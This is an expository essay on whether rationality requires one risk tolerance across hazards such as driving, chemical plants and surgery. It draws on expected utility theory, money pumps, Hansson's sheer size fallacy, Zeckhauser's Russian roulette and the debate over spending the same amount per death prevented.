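# Does rationality require a single risk tolerance across all hazards?

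## Three meanings of risk tolerance

Risk tolerance is the willingness of a person, company or government to accept a chance of harm. Doctors, engineers, investors and regulators all use the term, and they disagree about whether risk tolerance should be uniform across hazards (sources of possible harm, such as roads, reactors or surgical procedures). The question is whether it is irrational to accept a given chance of death from one hazard but refuse the same chance from another. Many economists favour at least one kind of uniformity. *The Value of Life* (Elvik, 2018), a history of attempts to put a money value on road safety, sets out their case for paying the same amount per death prevented. *Seven Myths of Risk*, by the philosopher Hansson (2000), lists the demand for common standards in all sectors of society as one of its myths.

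A woman might drive to work every day, refuse to live near a chemical plant, and agree to an operation that kills one patient in fifty, even if living by the plant would add less to her chance of dying this year than driving does. A spokesman for the plant may point this out to her. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) advises plant managers on how to make such comparisons, and notes under *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* that company spokespeople mostly offer them to reassure. Sandman later wrote that the worst of these comparisons fail because they match a hazard that outrages people with one that does not.

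The spokesman may be right that the commuter has contradicted herself, but that depends on what he thinks she should have held constant.

### Ceiling, price and attitude

Risk tolerance may mean a probability ceiling, the highest chance of a given harm that a person will accept. If rationality requires the same ceiling for all hazards, anyone who accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year must also accept every other hazard that is no more likely to kill them.

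He may mean her exchange rate, the amount of money or other benefit she trades for a small change in the chance of harm. If so, he is demanding that she put the same value on a one-in-a-million chance of death wherever it comes from.

Risk tolerance may also mean a person's risk attitude, which is how the spread of an option's possible outcomes, apart from their average, affects how much she values it. Someone who takes a sure $1,000 over a coin toss for $2,200 or nothing gives up $100 on average to avoid the spread. In this sense, having a single risk tolerance would mean being equally cautious about money, health and everything else.

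Some invented figures show that a person can trade money against risk at a constant rate without having a single ceiling on the risks she accepts. The commuter demands $10 for every one-in-a-million chance of death that she takes on. Driving adds 100 in a million a year, so she wants at least $1,000 for it, and she drives because the job is worth $6,000 more to her than the one she could walk to. The house by the plant adds only 20 in a million, for which she wants $200, but she turns it down because it is only $150 a year cheaper. She accepts the operation because it lowers her chance of dying from 10 in 100 if the illness is left alone to 2 in 100, and no price comes into it. No single ceiling fits these choices, because she has accepted risks of 20,000 in a million from surgery and 100 in a million from driving but refused 20 in a million from the house.

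Her neighbour does the reverse, keeping the same ceiling for every hazard but varying his exchange rate between money and safety. He never accepts more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from any source. But he has paid $500 for a car feature that cuts his chance of death by 2 in 100,000, and declined a $50 smoke alarm that would have cut it by the same amount. If he had bought the alarm instead of the car feature, he would be just as safe and $450 richer, so his choice looks like a mistake unless dying in a fire and dying in a crash differ in some way that matters to him.

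Risk attitude can vary while the exchange rate stays the same. Suppose the commuter chooses the coin toss for $2,200 over the sure $1,000, but prefers a treatment that is certain to add ten years to her life over one with an even chance of adding twenty-two years or none. She is more cautious about years of life than about money. Both choices are consistent with her charging $10 for each millionth.

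Economists usually report exchange rates for death as the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is a person's willingness to pay for a small cut in the chance of death, divided by the size of the cut. In Elvik's worked example people pay 500, in any currency, for a cut of 2 in 100,000:

500 ÷ (2/100,000) = 25,000,000

The neighbour's value of a statistical life (VSL) is also at least that much when he buys car safety, but it is below 2.5 million when he declines a smoke alarm. The commuter's VSL is 10 million in every case.

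The name misleads people, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has considered dropping it. In EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* the explanation runs through a group: if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Nobody has stated a price for the certain death of any particular person. Agencies nevertheless put such figures to daily use. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, while EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis. (The gap is smaller than it looks, because of the different years.)

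Actual exchange rates are hard to measure. Elvik cites a review of 856 survey estimates in which the highest VSL was more than 44,000 times the lowest. He attributes part of the variation to factors that in theory should not matter, such as the first sum an interviewer mentions. So when people in a survey appear to pay different prices for the same safety, the survey method may have produced the difference.

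### Expected utility

The standard account of rational choice under risk is expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. If an option leads to outcomes with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Utility here measures how strongly an agent prefers things, and theorists infer it from her choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Because the end points are arbitrary (1 and 5 would also work,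 with Bangkok at 4), the numbers can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's.

One argument for following this formula starts from a result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved in 1944 that a person's preferences over lotteries fit the formula if and only if those preferences meet four conditions, or axioms.

Completeness means that of any two options she prefers one or is indifferent. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this, as a later section discusses. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Independence means that the parts two gambles share don't affect her preference between them. For example, if she prefers surgery to tablets, she also prefers a 30% chance of surgery to a 30% chance of tablets, provided that the other 70% is the same in both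 gambles.

Continuity is the axiom that bears most directly on risk tolerance. Under it, no outcome is so bad that the commuter would refuse every chance of it, however small, for a modest gain. People often reject this when the outcome is their own death and the gain is $10, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a very small chance of being run over. The commuter would break continuity if she refused the house by the plant at every discount, however small the chance of a fatal leak, but she can refuse a chance of 20 in a million for $150 without breaking it.

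None of the axioms mentions hazards, and they don't imply a uniform ceiling on risk. The highest chance of death she can accept depends on what she stands to gain and lose, by a formula derived in the next section. The axioms imply a uniform exchange rate only where the outcomes at stake are the same to her. Whether rationality requires a uniform risk attitude is less settled. In expected utility theory, caution comes entirely from the utilities. If the second ten years of extra life are worth less to her than the first ten, she will avoid gambling with those extra years, but her utilities for money may have a different shape. Risk-weighted expected utility, a rival theory examined in a later section, treats caution as a separate factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of such rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory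 and lists risk aversion and incommensurable goods among four major challenges to it.

### A loss in three trades

The best-known argument for the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave her with a sure loss. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an example in which a dean in 1955 has three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate starts with A. He prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank brings much more prestige for slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A because the pay gap between them is big enough to outweigh the prestige.

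He pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a last $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he began with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

One reply is that a candidate who foresees the whole sequence would stop, and Gustafsson grants this. Knowing that he would pay to get from B back to A, the candidate refuses to give up C and avoids the loss. Gustafsson then rearranges the offers. The dean first asks for a small fee to let the candidate keep A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if he refuses that too, C for A. The candidate can foresee that he would take C at the last step. Since he prefers B to C, he would therefore take B at the step before. But he prefers A, even less the fee, to B. His foresight therefore leads him to pay at once for something he could have kept for free.

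Gustafsson claims that there are money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only something close to one. The case against refusing any chance of death, which violates continuity, is to that extent weaker than the case against cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity.

The commuter prefers driving to walking, one house to another, and surgery to waiting. These three separate pairs don't form a cycle, so no trader could use them to trade her back to the option she started with. To use her as a money pump, he would have to find options that she ranks in a cycle, or two outcomes that she treats as the same in one trade and as different in the next.

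That last possibility lets her avoid the charge of inconsistency, perhaps too easily. The candidate could likewise say that contract A after a round of bribery differs from contract A before it, and with enough redescription nobody is ever inconsistent. Gustafsson prevents this with the rule that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Under this rule, much of the dispute about uniform exchange rates across hazards becomes a dispute about whether a rational person must be indifferent between dying in a car and dying from a chemical leak. A money pump can't settle that, because we have to decide which outcomes are the same before we can construct one.

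### Incoherent or merely wrong

The axioms are coherence norms: they require preferences to fit together but leave open what to value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives a test for such norms. In its example, Ravi believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he cannot sensibly keep the two. Gambling one's life savings on a horse is a different kind of failing, because the gambler's attitudes may fit together perfectly even though there are strong reasons against the bet.

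People who call the commuter irrational often mean that, like the gambler, she responds poorly to reasons. Perhaps she thinks the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her each year, when the evidence points to 20 in a million. Her refusal then follows sensibly from a mistaken belief. Or perhaps she dreads chemicals more than a sensible person would. That is a criticism of her values, and anyone who makes it should explain why dread should not count. Separating poor response to reasons from incoherence is useful here because the two accusations call for different evidence. Some philosophers deny that the distinction is deep, and a few try to reduce incoherence to poor response to reasons.

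Suppose she said that she refused the house because she intends to keep her chance of dying as low as she can. Her attitudes would then be incoherent, because she believes that this requires giving up the car and she has no intention of giving it up. It is incoherent to intend an end without intending what one believes to be the necessary means. She could resolve the conflict by dropping her intention to minimize her chance of dying, and still keep all three choices.

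### One chooser or many

All of this applies to a single decision-maker. Elvik takes an example from the economists Hills and Jones-Lee in which two transport projects cost the same. Project A saves 450,000 a year in vehicle running costs and prevents one death, while project B saves 150,000 and prevents four. An official who picks A gives up three lives for 300,000, and so values a life at less than 100,000. One who picks B values it at 100,000 or more. If the same official picks A in spring and B in autumn, with nothing else changed, she needs to explain the difference. If the roads ministry picks A and the railways ministry picks B, the choices may come from two officials, each with coherent preferences. The public may still get less safety for its money than it could have had, which is a serious objection to how government is organized but does not show that anyone's preferences are incoherent.

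Adding up harms and benefits across people also hides how they are distributed. Hansson points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and he describes a polluting factory whose economic benefits to the whole of Sweden outweigh the total harm to health. The neighbours bear all of that harm and receive a small share of the benefits. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to such risks by others, and that, with rare exceptions, this right can be overridden only when the exposure is in that person's own interest. The commuter's drive easily passes this test because she gets both the extra chance of death and the better salary. The spokesman would have to show how the plant benefits its existing neighbours, who had no say in its arrival, and a comparison with the chance of death on the road does not show that.

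## How the acceptable chance of death depends on what is at stake

Under expected utility theory, the highest chance of death that a person should accept from an activity depends on what she gains if she survives and what she loses if she doesn't. Let L be the value to her of life without the activity, b the extra value that the activity adds if she survives it, and p the chance that it kills her. Death has value 0, which only fixes where the scale starts. If she declines, she has L. If she goes ahead, she has a chance of 1 − p of getting L + b, and otherwise she gets nothing. The activity is worth taking when

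(1 − p)(L + b) > L

and rearranging this gives her probability ceiling:

p < b/(L + b)

Suppose she has 40 years to live, or about 350,000 hours, and values every hour equally. If a walk in the hills is worth one extra hour of life to her, her ceiling for it is 1 in 350,641, or about 3 in a million. If a sailing trip is worth an extra day, her ceiling is 1 in 14,611, or about 7 in 100,000. Now suppose she falls ill and has one year left, but an operation would give her twenty years if she survives it. She would lose one year by dying and gain nineteen by surviving, so she should have the operation if the chance of death is below 19/20, or 95%. Her ceiling for the operation is more than 300,000 times her ceiling for the walk, even though her utility function is the same.

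Valuing every year equally is a strong assumption, and probably few people would have an operation that kills 94 patients in 100. If the value of a life instead grows with the square root of its length, later years add less than earlier ones. Her ceiling for the operation then falls to 78%, and her ceilings for the walk and the sailing trip fall by about half. She is more cautious about all three, but her ceiling for the operation is now a larger multiple of the other two.

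Under the formula, one exchange rate also produces a different ceiling for each benefit. When p is small, b/(L + b) is almost the same as b/L, so a woman with 40 years left demands about 21 minutes of extra life for each one-in-a-million chance of death, whether she is walking or sailing. The commuter of the previous section charges $10 for each millionth, so her L is $10 million. The job she drives to pays an extra $6,000, which puts her ceiling at about 600 in a million, well above the 100 that driving adds. The house by the plant adds 20 in a million, which is over the ceiling of 15 set by its $150 discount.

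The rate rises at large chances of death, because she collects the benefit only if she survives. To accept a 50% chance of death, she would need a benefit worth as much as all the life she is risking, or about 42 minutes for each millionth, twice the rate for a walk. No benefit that she must survive to collect, however large, would justify certain death.

### What people accept

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), they argue that people accept options, not risks. People weigh an option's chance of harm along with its benefits, its costs and the alternatives, so a person may choose it while disliking the chance of harm as much as anyone.

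An acceptable risk can therefore become unacceptable without changing in size, when a safer alternative appears. Suppose patients accept an anaesthetic that kills 1 in 10,000 because operating without one would be worse. If a new anaesthetic then becomes available that works equally well, costs the same and kills 1 in 100,000, patients should refuse the old one, even though neither its risk nor their caution has changed.

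When b is zero, the ceiling is zero too, so no chance of death is small enough to be acceptable without some benefit. This counts against what regulators call de minimis risk, a probability so low that they can ignore it whatever its source. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also called *Acceptable Risk*, challenges that idea, arguing that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits. He adds that the views of everyone who may face a risk should count in deciding whether it is acceptable. There is still a practical case for thresholds, since investigating every one-in-a-billion chance of harm would take time that a regulator could spend on larger ones. But this doesn't show that a pointless risk is acceptable when someone can remove it without giving anything up.

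### The sheer size fallacy

When the spokesman for the chemical plant compares it with driving, he is using a pattern of argument that Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, calls the sheer size fallacy. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. People accept X.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. Therefore, people should accept Y.

Hansson gives two examples, which Judith Curry reprints in a blog post also titled *Fallacies of risk*. In one, people must accept a chemical exposure because it is less dangerous than lightning, and in the other, they must accept a technology because it is less likely to kill them than a falling meteorite.

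The first premise describes what people do, but the conclusion is about what they should do. People put up with the risk of lightning because they cannot decline it, and they accept some risks, such as driving home drunk, that they should refuse. The argument therefore needs a stronger first premise, that people are right to accept X.

Even then the argument is invalid, because its second premise compares only the sizes of the risks, and Y may have a lower ceiling than X. The commuter is a counterexample. She is right to accept driving, at 100 in a million, and also right to refuse the house, at only 20 in a million, because her ceiling for the house is 15 in a million.

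One premise missing from the inference is that Y brings benefits at least as great as X's. If the house by the plant were $6,000 a year cheaper, and that saving were worth as much to her as the better job, she could not sensibly accept a 100 in a million chance of death for the job and refuse a 20 in a million chance for the house.

The argument also requires the alternatives to be the same. In Hansson's example, a regulator should compare a pesticide with the other pesticides, or methods without pesticides, that could replace it. The alternatives include what happens to someone who declines the risk. The commuter is right to have her operation because her illness is more dangerous than the operation. She would be wrong to accept a safer operation, one that kills 1 in 100, for an illness that kills 1 in 1,000 and causes no other trouble.

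Finally, the same people must bear the risk and receive the benefits. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, notes that someone seeking a fortune may endanger himself or somebody else, and that the two risks need not be equally acceptable even if they are equally large.

The conclusion follows from all of these premises if the harm at stake is the same. If people are right to accept X, X is better for them than the alternatives. Y is better than X because it has the same benefits and a smaller chance of the same harm to the same people. By transitivity, Y is also better than the alternatives.

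Hansson says that comparisons between risks can guide a decision directly only when the risks belong to alternatives in that decision. This is mostly right, but a comparison can also reveal a mistake across two decisions. Suppose someone takes a dangerous road to the shops on Monday but refuses a safer one on Tuesday, when the errand and everything else are the same. She should be able to explain the difference, even though she never had to choose between the two roads.

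Hansson also lists a converse fallacy, that people who refuse a small risk must refuse every larger one. The commuter's operation, with a 20,000 in a million chance of death, is a counterexample.

### When death is likely anyway

The formula so far assumes that she is safe if she declines, which a patient usually is not. Call her baseline risk, the chance that she will die if she declines, q. Declining is then worth (1 − q)L, and she should accept when

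(1 − p)(L + b) > (1 − q)L

The commuter's operation removes a threat to her life and adds nothing else, so b is zero and the condition becomes p < q. She should accept any chance of death from surgery below the 10 in 100 she faces without it.

A sick person has reason to take more chances with surgery, which replaces the danger from her illness, but not with driving, which adds a separate danger. She has to survive the illness whether or not she drives, so 1 − q multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving the original ceiling, b/(L + b). A person with an even chance of dying of cancer has no more reason than before to stop wearing a seat belt, provided that her life after recovery would be as long and as good as it would have been without the cancer.

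The amount the commuter should pay for safety does rise with her baseline chance of dying, q, if money is worthless to her once she is dead. A given small cut in q gains her the same expected utility whatever q is, but the money she spends is a loss to her only if she survives, which has a probability of 1 − q. The price she is willing to pay therefore rises in proportion to 1/(1 − q). If she pays $10 to reduce her chance of dying by one in a million when she is healthy, she should pay about $11 for the same reduction when she has a 10% chance of dying and $20 when she has a 50% chance.

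In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the "dead-anyway" effect. They point out that someone with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything she has on a small chance of a cure. The effect is negligible for everyday hazards, because raising the commuter's baseline risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would add less than a cent to the $10 she is willing to pay. So it can't explain why somebody would pay ten times as much for safety in a car as for safety at home.

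### The fourth bullet and the last

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed a sharper case in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, and credited it to Zeckhauser. Someone must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver and may pay to have one bullet removed first. Should she pay more to go from four bullets to three, or from one to none? Either removal lowers her chance of death by the same amount, one sixth.

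Let u(w) be the utility of being alive with wealth w, and let death have utility 0 however much money she leaves. With one bullet, she survives with probability 5/6. The most she should pay to remove it is the sum x that leaves her no better or worse off:

u(w − x) = (5/6)u(w)

With four bullets she survives with probability 2/6, and removing one raises this to 3/6. The most she should pay is the sum y for which

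(3/6)u(w − y) = (2/6)u(w)

and so u(w − y) = (2/3)u(w). Since 2/3 is less than 5/6, she is left with less money in the second case, which means that y is larger than x. She should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only one. The proof requires only that she prefers more money to less while she is alive.

Kahneman and Tversky say that most people feel the opposite and would pay much more to remove the last bullet, though they give no survey figures for this example. Pratt and Zeckhauser link this preference to the certainty effect, people's tendency to value a given change in probability more when it ends in certainty. For example, they say people value cutting the chance of death from 0.1 to zero more than cutting it from 0.3 to 0.2.

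Steven Landsburg's *Another Rationality Test* (2011) compares what a Russian roulette player should pay to remove both of two bullets from a six-chamber revolver with what she should pay to remove one of four. She should pay the same for each. Removing both bullets raises her chance of survival from 4/6 to 1, and removing one of four raises it from 2/6 to 3/6. Each multiplies her chance of survival by 1.5, and if money matters to her only while she is alive, the price depends only on that proportional increase. This is hard to believe, because the first payment makes her safe and the second leaves her with an even chance of being shot.

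A coin toss makes the equality easier to accept. Suppose that heads will kill her, and that on tails she faces a revolver with two bullets. Her overall chance of survival is 1/2 × 4/6, or 2/6, as it would be with four bullets and no coin. Emptying the revolver would raise it to 3/6. Now suppose she would pay $20,000 to remove two bullets out of two but only $10,000 to remove one out of four, and someone offers to empty the revolver for $15,000 if the coin lands tails. Before the toss she plans to refuse, because the offer is equivalent to removing one bullet of four. If the coin lands tails she accepts, because she now faces two bullets and can remove both. Her plan was only about what to do on tails, so she has learned nothing from the toss that should change it. She violates the independence axiom by letting the chance of dying on heads, which is the same whether or not she pays, change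 her preference. Some decision theorists reject the axiom, for reasons covered in the later section on risk attitudes.

The assumption about money is easier to attack. In a forum discussion titled *Zeckhauser's roulette*, one commenter objects to assuming that the player has no heirs and that her money vanishes when she dies, and says that intuition works badly under such odd conditions. If she values money equally whether she lives or dies, perhaps because it would go to her children, she should pay the same to remove one of four bullets as to remove the only bullet. If her children would need the money more after her death, she should pay less to remove one of four, which is the answer most people give.

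However, the original result holds even if money is only somewhat less valuable after death. Pratt and Zeckhauser use an example in which the utility of wealth w is 10 + 5 ln(w) in life and ln(w) in death, so a bequest has some value but an extra dollar is worth five times as much to the living. These functions imply that a player facing the revolver with a wealth of 50 should pay about 29 to remove the only bullet and about 38 to remove one of four.

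She might also say that an empty revolver frees her from fear, which she can count as a separate benefit under expected utility theory. But the fear would last only until she pulled the trigger, and in this example the relief would have to be worth more than she would pay to avoid a substantial chance of being shot. It seems more likely that people misjudge the case or are thinking of their families.

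### Large payments and other people's money

A second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect, can offset the first. Someone who faces a large danger alone has to pay to remove it herself, and each payment leaves her poorer and more reluctant to make the next. They suggest that a community living near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a danger that would kill a tenth of a person on average, but hardly any individual with a one-in-ten chance of dying would spend that much to remove it.

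To see which effect is stronger, they model a population of 100 in which one person will die on average, and vary how many people share the danger. At one extreme, one person faces certain death, and at the other, everyone has a 1% chance of dying. When a program removes a tenth of the danger, the group's total willingness to pay is highest if one person bears all the danger, because of the dead-anyway effect. When the program removes a quarter, the total is highest if everyone shares the danger, because one person can't afford to pay as much as a hundred people would together. So even in this simple model, a group isn't always willing to pay more to reduce a concentrated danger.

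Both effects depend on gaps in the insurance market. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) object that Pratt and Zeckhauser assume away life insurance and annuities when they explain the dead-anyway effect. An annuity lets a person trade money she would otherwise leave behind at death for a larger income while she lives, so a high chance of dying no longer makes her money nearly worthless to her. Pratt and Zeckhauser acknowledge this and state a theorem that if people start with identical prospects and can buy fair insurance against every outcome, their total willingness to pay does not depend on how the danger is spread among them. Real insurance falls well short of this, and a patient who has just received a fatal diagnosis will find it difficult to buy any.

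Pratt and Zeckhauser deny that governments should therefore spend more per death prevented on people who are already in great danger. A dying patient spends freely because her money has lost most of its value to her, but a health service spends money raised from everyone, and most of those people will survive and still value what they gave up. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before learning who would be in danger. If everyone had the same wealth and the lives saved were equally long and good, people would want the last dollar to buy the same reduction in the chance of death wherever the government spent it.

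Methods of adding up welfare disagree about whether a given cut in risk is worth more when it goes to someone with a higher baseline risk. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich 2012) compares several methods using a model in which each person has one utility function for life and another for death. In conventional cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what individuals would pay, the cut is worth more at a higher baseline risk. A utilitarian who adds up expected utilities values it equally at every baseline, because an extra chance of survival always adds the same amount of utility. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, favour the person in greater danger if they apply that weight to people's prospects, since hers are worse. Those who apply it to final outcomes do not favour her, because her baseline risk doesn't affect how well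 off she ends up if she lives or if she dies.

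## The argument for paying the same price to prevent each death

Economists who ask for consistency about risk usually want officials to spend the same amount to prevent each death, whatever its cause. They argue that officials who do otherwise could prevent more deaths with the same money. Elvik reproduces a 1983 example in which Hills and Jones-Lee compare spending on trains and buses.

The trains and buses carry the same number of people, but without safety spending, 10 passengers a year die on the trains and 40 on the buses. The table shows the annual cost, in thousands, of reducing deaths to each level.

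| Train deaths | Total cost | Cost per extra death prevented | Bus deaths | Total cost | Cost per extra death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – | 40 | 0 | – |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| 8 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 250 | 17 |
| 7 | 65 | 25 | 15 | 420 | 34 |
| 6 | 100 | 35 | 12 | 590 | 57 |
| 5 | 160 | 60 | 10 | 750 | 80 |
| 4 | 220 | 60 | 9 | 860 | 110 |
| 3 | 350 | 130 | 8 | 1,000 | 140 |
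| | | | 7 | 1,180 | 180 |
| | | | 6 | 1,420 | 240 |

Suppose an official sets the same limit for trains and buses, 0.9 deaths per million passenger-kilometres, or nine deaths a year on each. Meeting it costs 15 on the trains and 860 on the buses, so she prevents 32 deaths for 875. But preventing the last of those bus deaths costs 110, while preventing one more train death would cost 25. If she lets bus deaths rise from 9 to 12, she saves 270 and can spend 145 of it to cut train deaths from 9 to 5. She then prevents 33 deaths for 750.

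A price of 60 per death on both modes leads her to the same plan. (The next step on the trains also costs exactly 60. If she takes it, she prevents 34 deaths for 810, which is still less than she spent under the limit.)

Now suppose that she pays up to 100 per death prevented on the trains but only 25 on the buses. She cuts train deaths to 4 and bus deaths to 20, and so prevents 26 deaths for 470. She could have prevented 27 for 460 by leaving train deaths at 8, which saves 180, and cutting bus deaths to 15, which costs another 170.

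Both the equal limit and the unequal prices waste lives. Each is a dominated choice, meaning that some available alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none.

A single price can't produce this kind of waste, and the proof is short. Call the price v. On each mode the official chooses the level of safety that makes

v × (deaths prevented) − cost

as large as possible, so the total for both modes is also as large as possible. If some other plan prevented more deaths for less money, its total would be larger still, which is a contradiction. The proof works for any price above zero. The official can avoid waste without knowing what a life is worth, provided that she uses the same figure everywhere.

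A plan can waste nothing even if no single price leads to it. No single price leads to the plan that prevents 27 deaths for 460, because at any price high enough to justify cutting bus deaths to 15, she would also cut train deaths to 7, which prevents 28 deaths for 485. If she has only 460 to spend, she wastes nothing by skipping that step on the trains, even though it costs less per death prevented than the last step she took on the buses. Because safety improvements come in discrete steps, a fixed budget can leave small differences in price between the modes, but that doesn't justify paying four times as much on one mode as on the other in this example.

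A bus passenger may still prefer the equal limit, since under the price of 60 she is more than twice as likely to die as a train passenger. If the official thinks equal safety is worth having for its own sake, the equal limit is no longer dominated, but choosing it means accepting one more death and 125 more in spending a year in exchange for equality.

### What governments pay

When Dawson estimated the cost of British road accidents in 1967, he hoped to derive a price for preventing a death from what the community already paid for fire brigades, lifeboats, and safer trains and ships. He warned that the figures might be too scattered to use, and they were. In the 35 policy analyses that Vaupel (1981) reviewed, the value of a life ranged from $55,000 to $7 million. Some of the gap is due to method, since fifteen of the analysts counted the victims' lost earnings and only seven relied on what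 people would pay for safety.

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published economic analyses of 587 American measures for preventing early death. Where they could, they revised the figures to fit one definition of cost per year of life saved. The median cost was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

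The costs in the train and bus table range from 8 to 240 per death prevented, but this spread alone doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. An official who applied a single price would leave the expensive steps undone. To show that a government pays inconsistent prices, one has to find it paying for expensive measures while neglecting cheap ones.

In 1996, Tengs and John Graham, who had supervised the research, estimated how many more lives the United States could save with the same spending. Tengs describes their method in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market think tank. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, and asked experts what share of the people who could benefit from each one actually received it. They estimated that the country was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving 592,000 years of life. If it spent the same money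 first on the measures that cost least per year of life saved, and nothing on those that cost more than about $600,000 per year, it would save 1.23 million years. Tengs estimates that this would save about 60,000 more lives a year.

One of her examples works like the trains and buses. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease, and treating those who have it, cost $236 per year of life saved, but one in five did not get it. Controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, and every plant had to do it. Moving $45,000 from the plants to the screening would have added a total of 192 years to the children's lives and, by her figures, taken a total of about three days from the lives of people near the plants.

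Graham later called the 60,000 deaths "statistical murder". The law professor Heinzerling (2002) found a serious problem with the number in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Ninety of the 185 measures were controls on toxic substances, and EPA had put only eleven of those into effect. Dropping a control that nobody has adopted frees no money for hospitals. Yet Tengs had told a Senate committee that the study assumed no uptake for only 20 of the 185 measures. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 controls that EPA never put into force as partly in use.

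Tengs answered that, according to the experts, some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, finds it hard to believe that firms would spend millions of dollars per life unless the law required it. She had asked Tengs and Graham what rates of uptake they assumed and got no answer. Her objection seems right, and without those rates an outsider can't tell how much a correction would reduce the 60,000.

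She also points out that over half of the lives saved in the calculation would come from expanding medical care, and less than 2% from shifting spending within EPA. So even if the total is right, it is poor evidence that environmental regulators could save many more people by reprioritizing their own rules.

Her criticism does not explain all of the inconsistency, however, because some of the expensive rules did go into force. Tengs cites an EPA rule on benzene from waste operations that went into force and cost $19 million per year of life saved, and a workplace standard for electricity generation that would have cost $59,000 per year of life saved but never went into force. If those figures are roughly right, a dollar spent on the workplace standard would have saved over 300 times as many years of life as a dollar spent on the benzene rule.

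Whether they are right depends partly on the benefits Tengs and Graham left out by counting only years of life. Environmental rules also protect rivers and wildlife, as Heinzerling notes, and many rules on toxic substances have a main purpose other than preventing cancer. Tengs replied that medicine and injury prevention also have uncounted benefits. They do (seat belts prevent broken legs), but that doesn't show that the omissions balance out.

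They also gave less weight to lives saved in the future. A rule that stops people inhaling a carcinogen today may prevent a death thirty years from now, and at a discount rate of 5% a year that death counts for less than a quarter of one prevented today. Tengs defended discounting with a standard argument that without it a government would never spend anything on saving lives, since it could always leave the money to earn interest and save more people later. Heinzerling calls this argument fantastical. Two analysts who both want one price for every death can rank the same two rules in opposite orders if only one of them discounts.

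Prices also clash in traffic safety, an example that doesn't involve cancer, ecosystems or discounting. To rank road projects, American states gave points to each kind of accident, with one point for an accident that only damages property. Elvik reports that Massachusetts gave 5 points to an accident with injuries and 10 to a fatal one, while Ohio gave 6.9 and 292.8. In Massachusetts, preventing three injury accidents therefore counted for more than preventing one fatal accident, but in Ohio it would have taken more than forty. Each state could apply its own points coherently. But if a single fund paid for both states' projects and let each state rank its own, the result would probably resemble the plan with unequal prices for trains and buses.

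### One decision at a time

Officials can unintentionally set unequal prices because each office looks only at its own hazard. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), the economists Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker study the same habit in people choosing between gambles for money. They use a pair of choices from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the first, a person can take $240 for certain or a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, she must either lose $750 for certain or take a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

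Many people take the sure $240 and then gamble on the loss. Together, these choices give them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices would give them a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Rabin and Weizsäcker ran the experiment with real money, 28% of participants chose the worse combination. The proportions were higher in a survey with large imaginary stakes. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that 89% of people make such choices one at a time.

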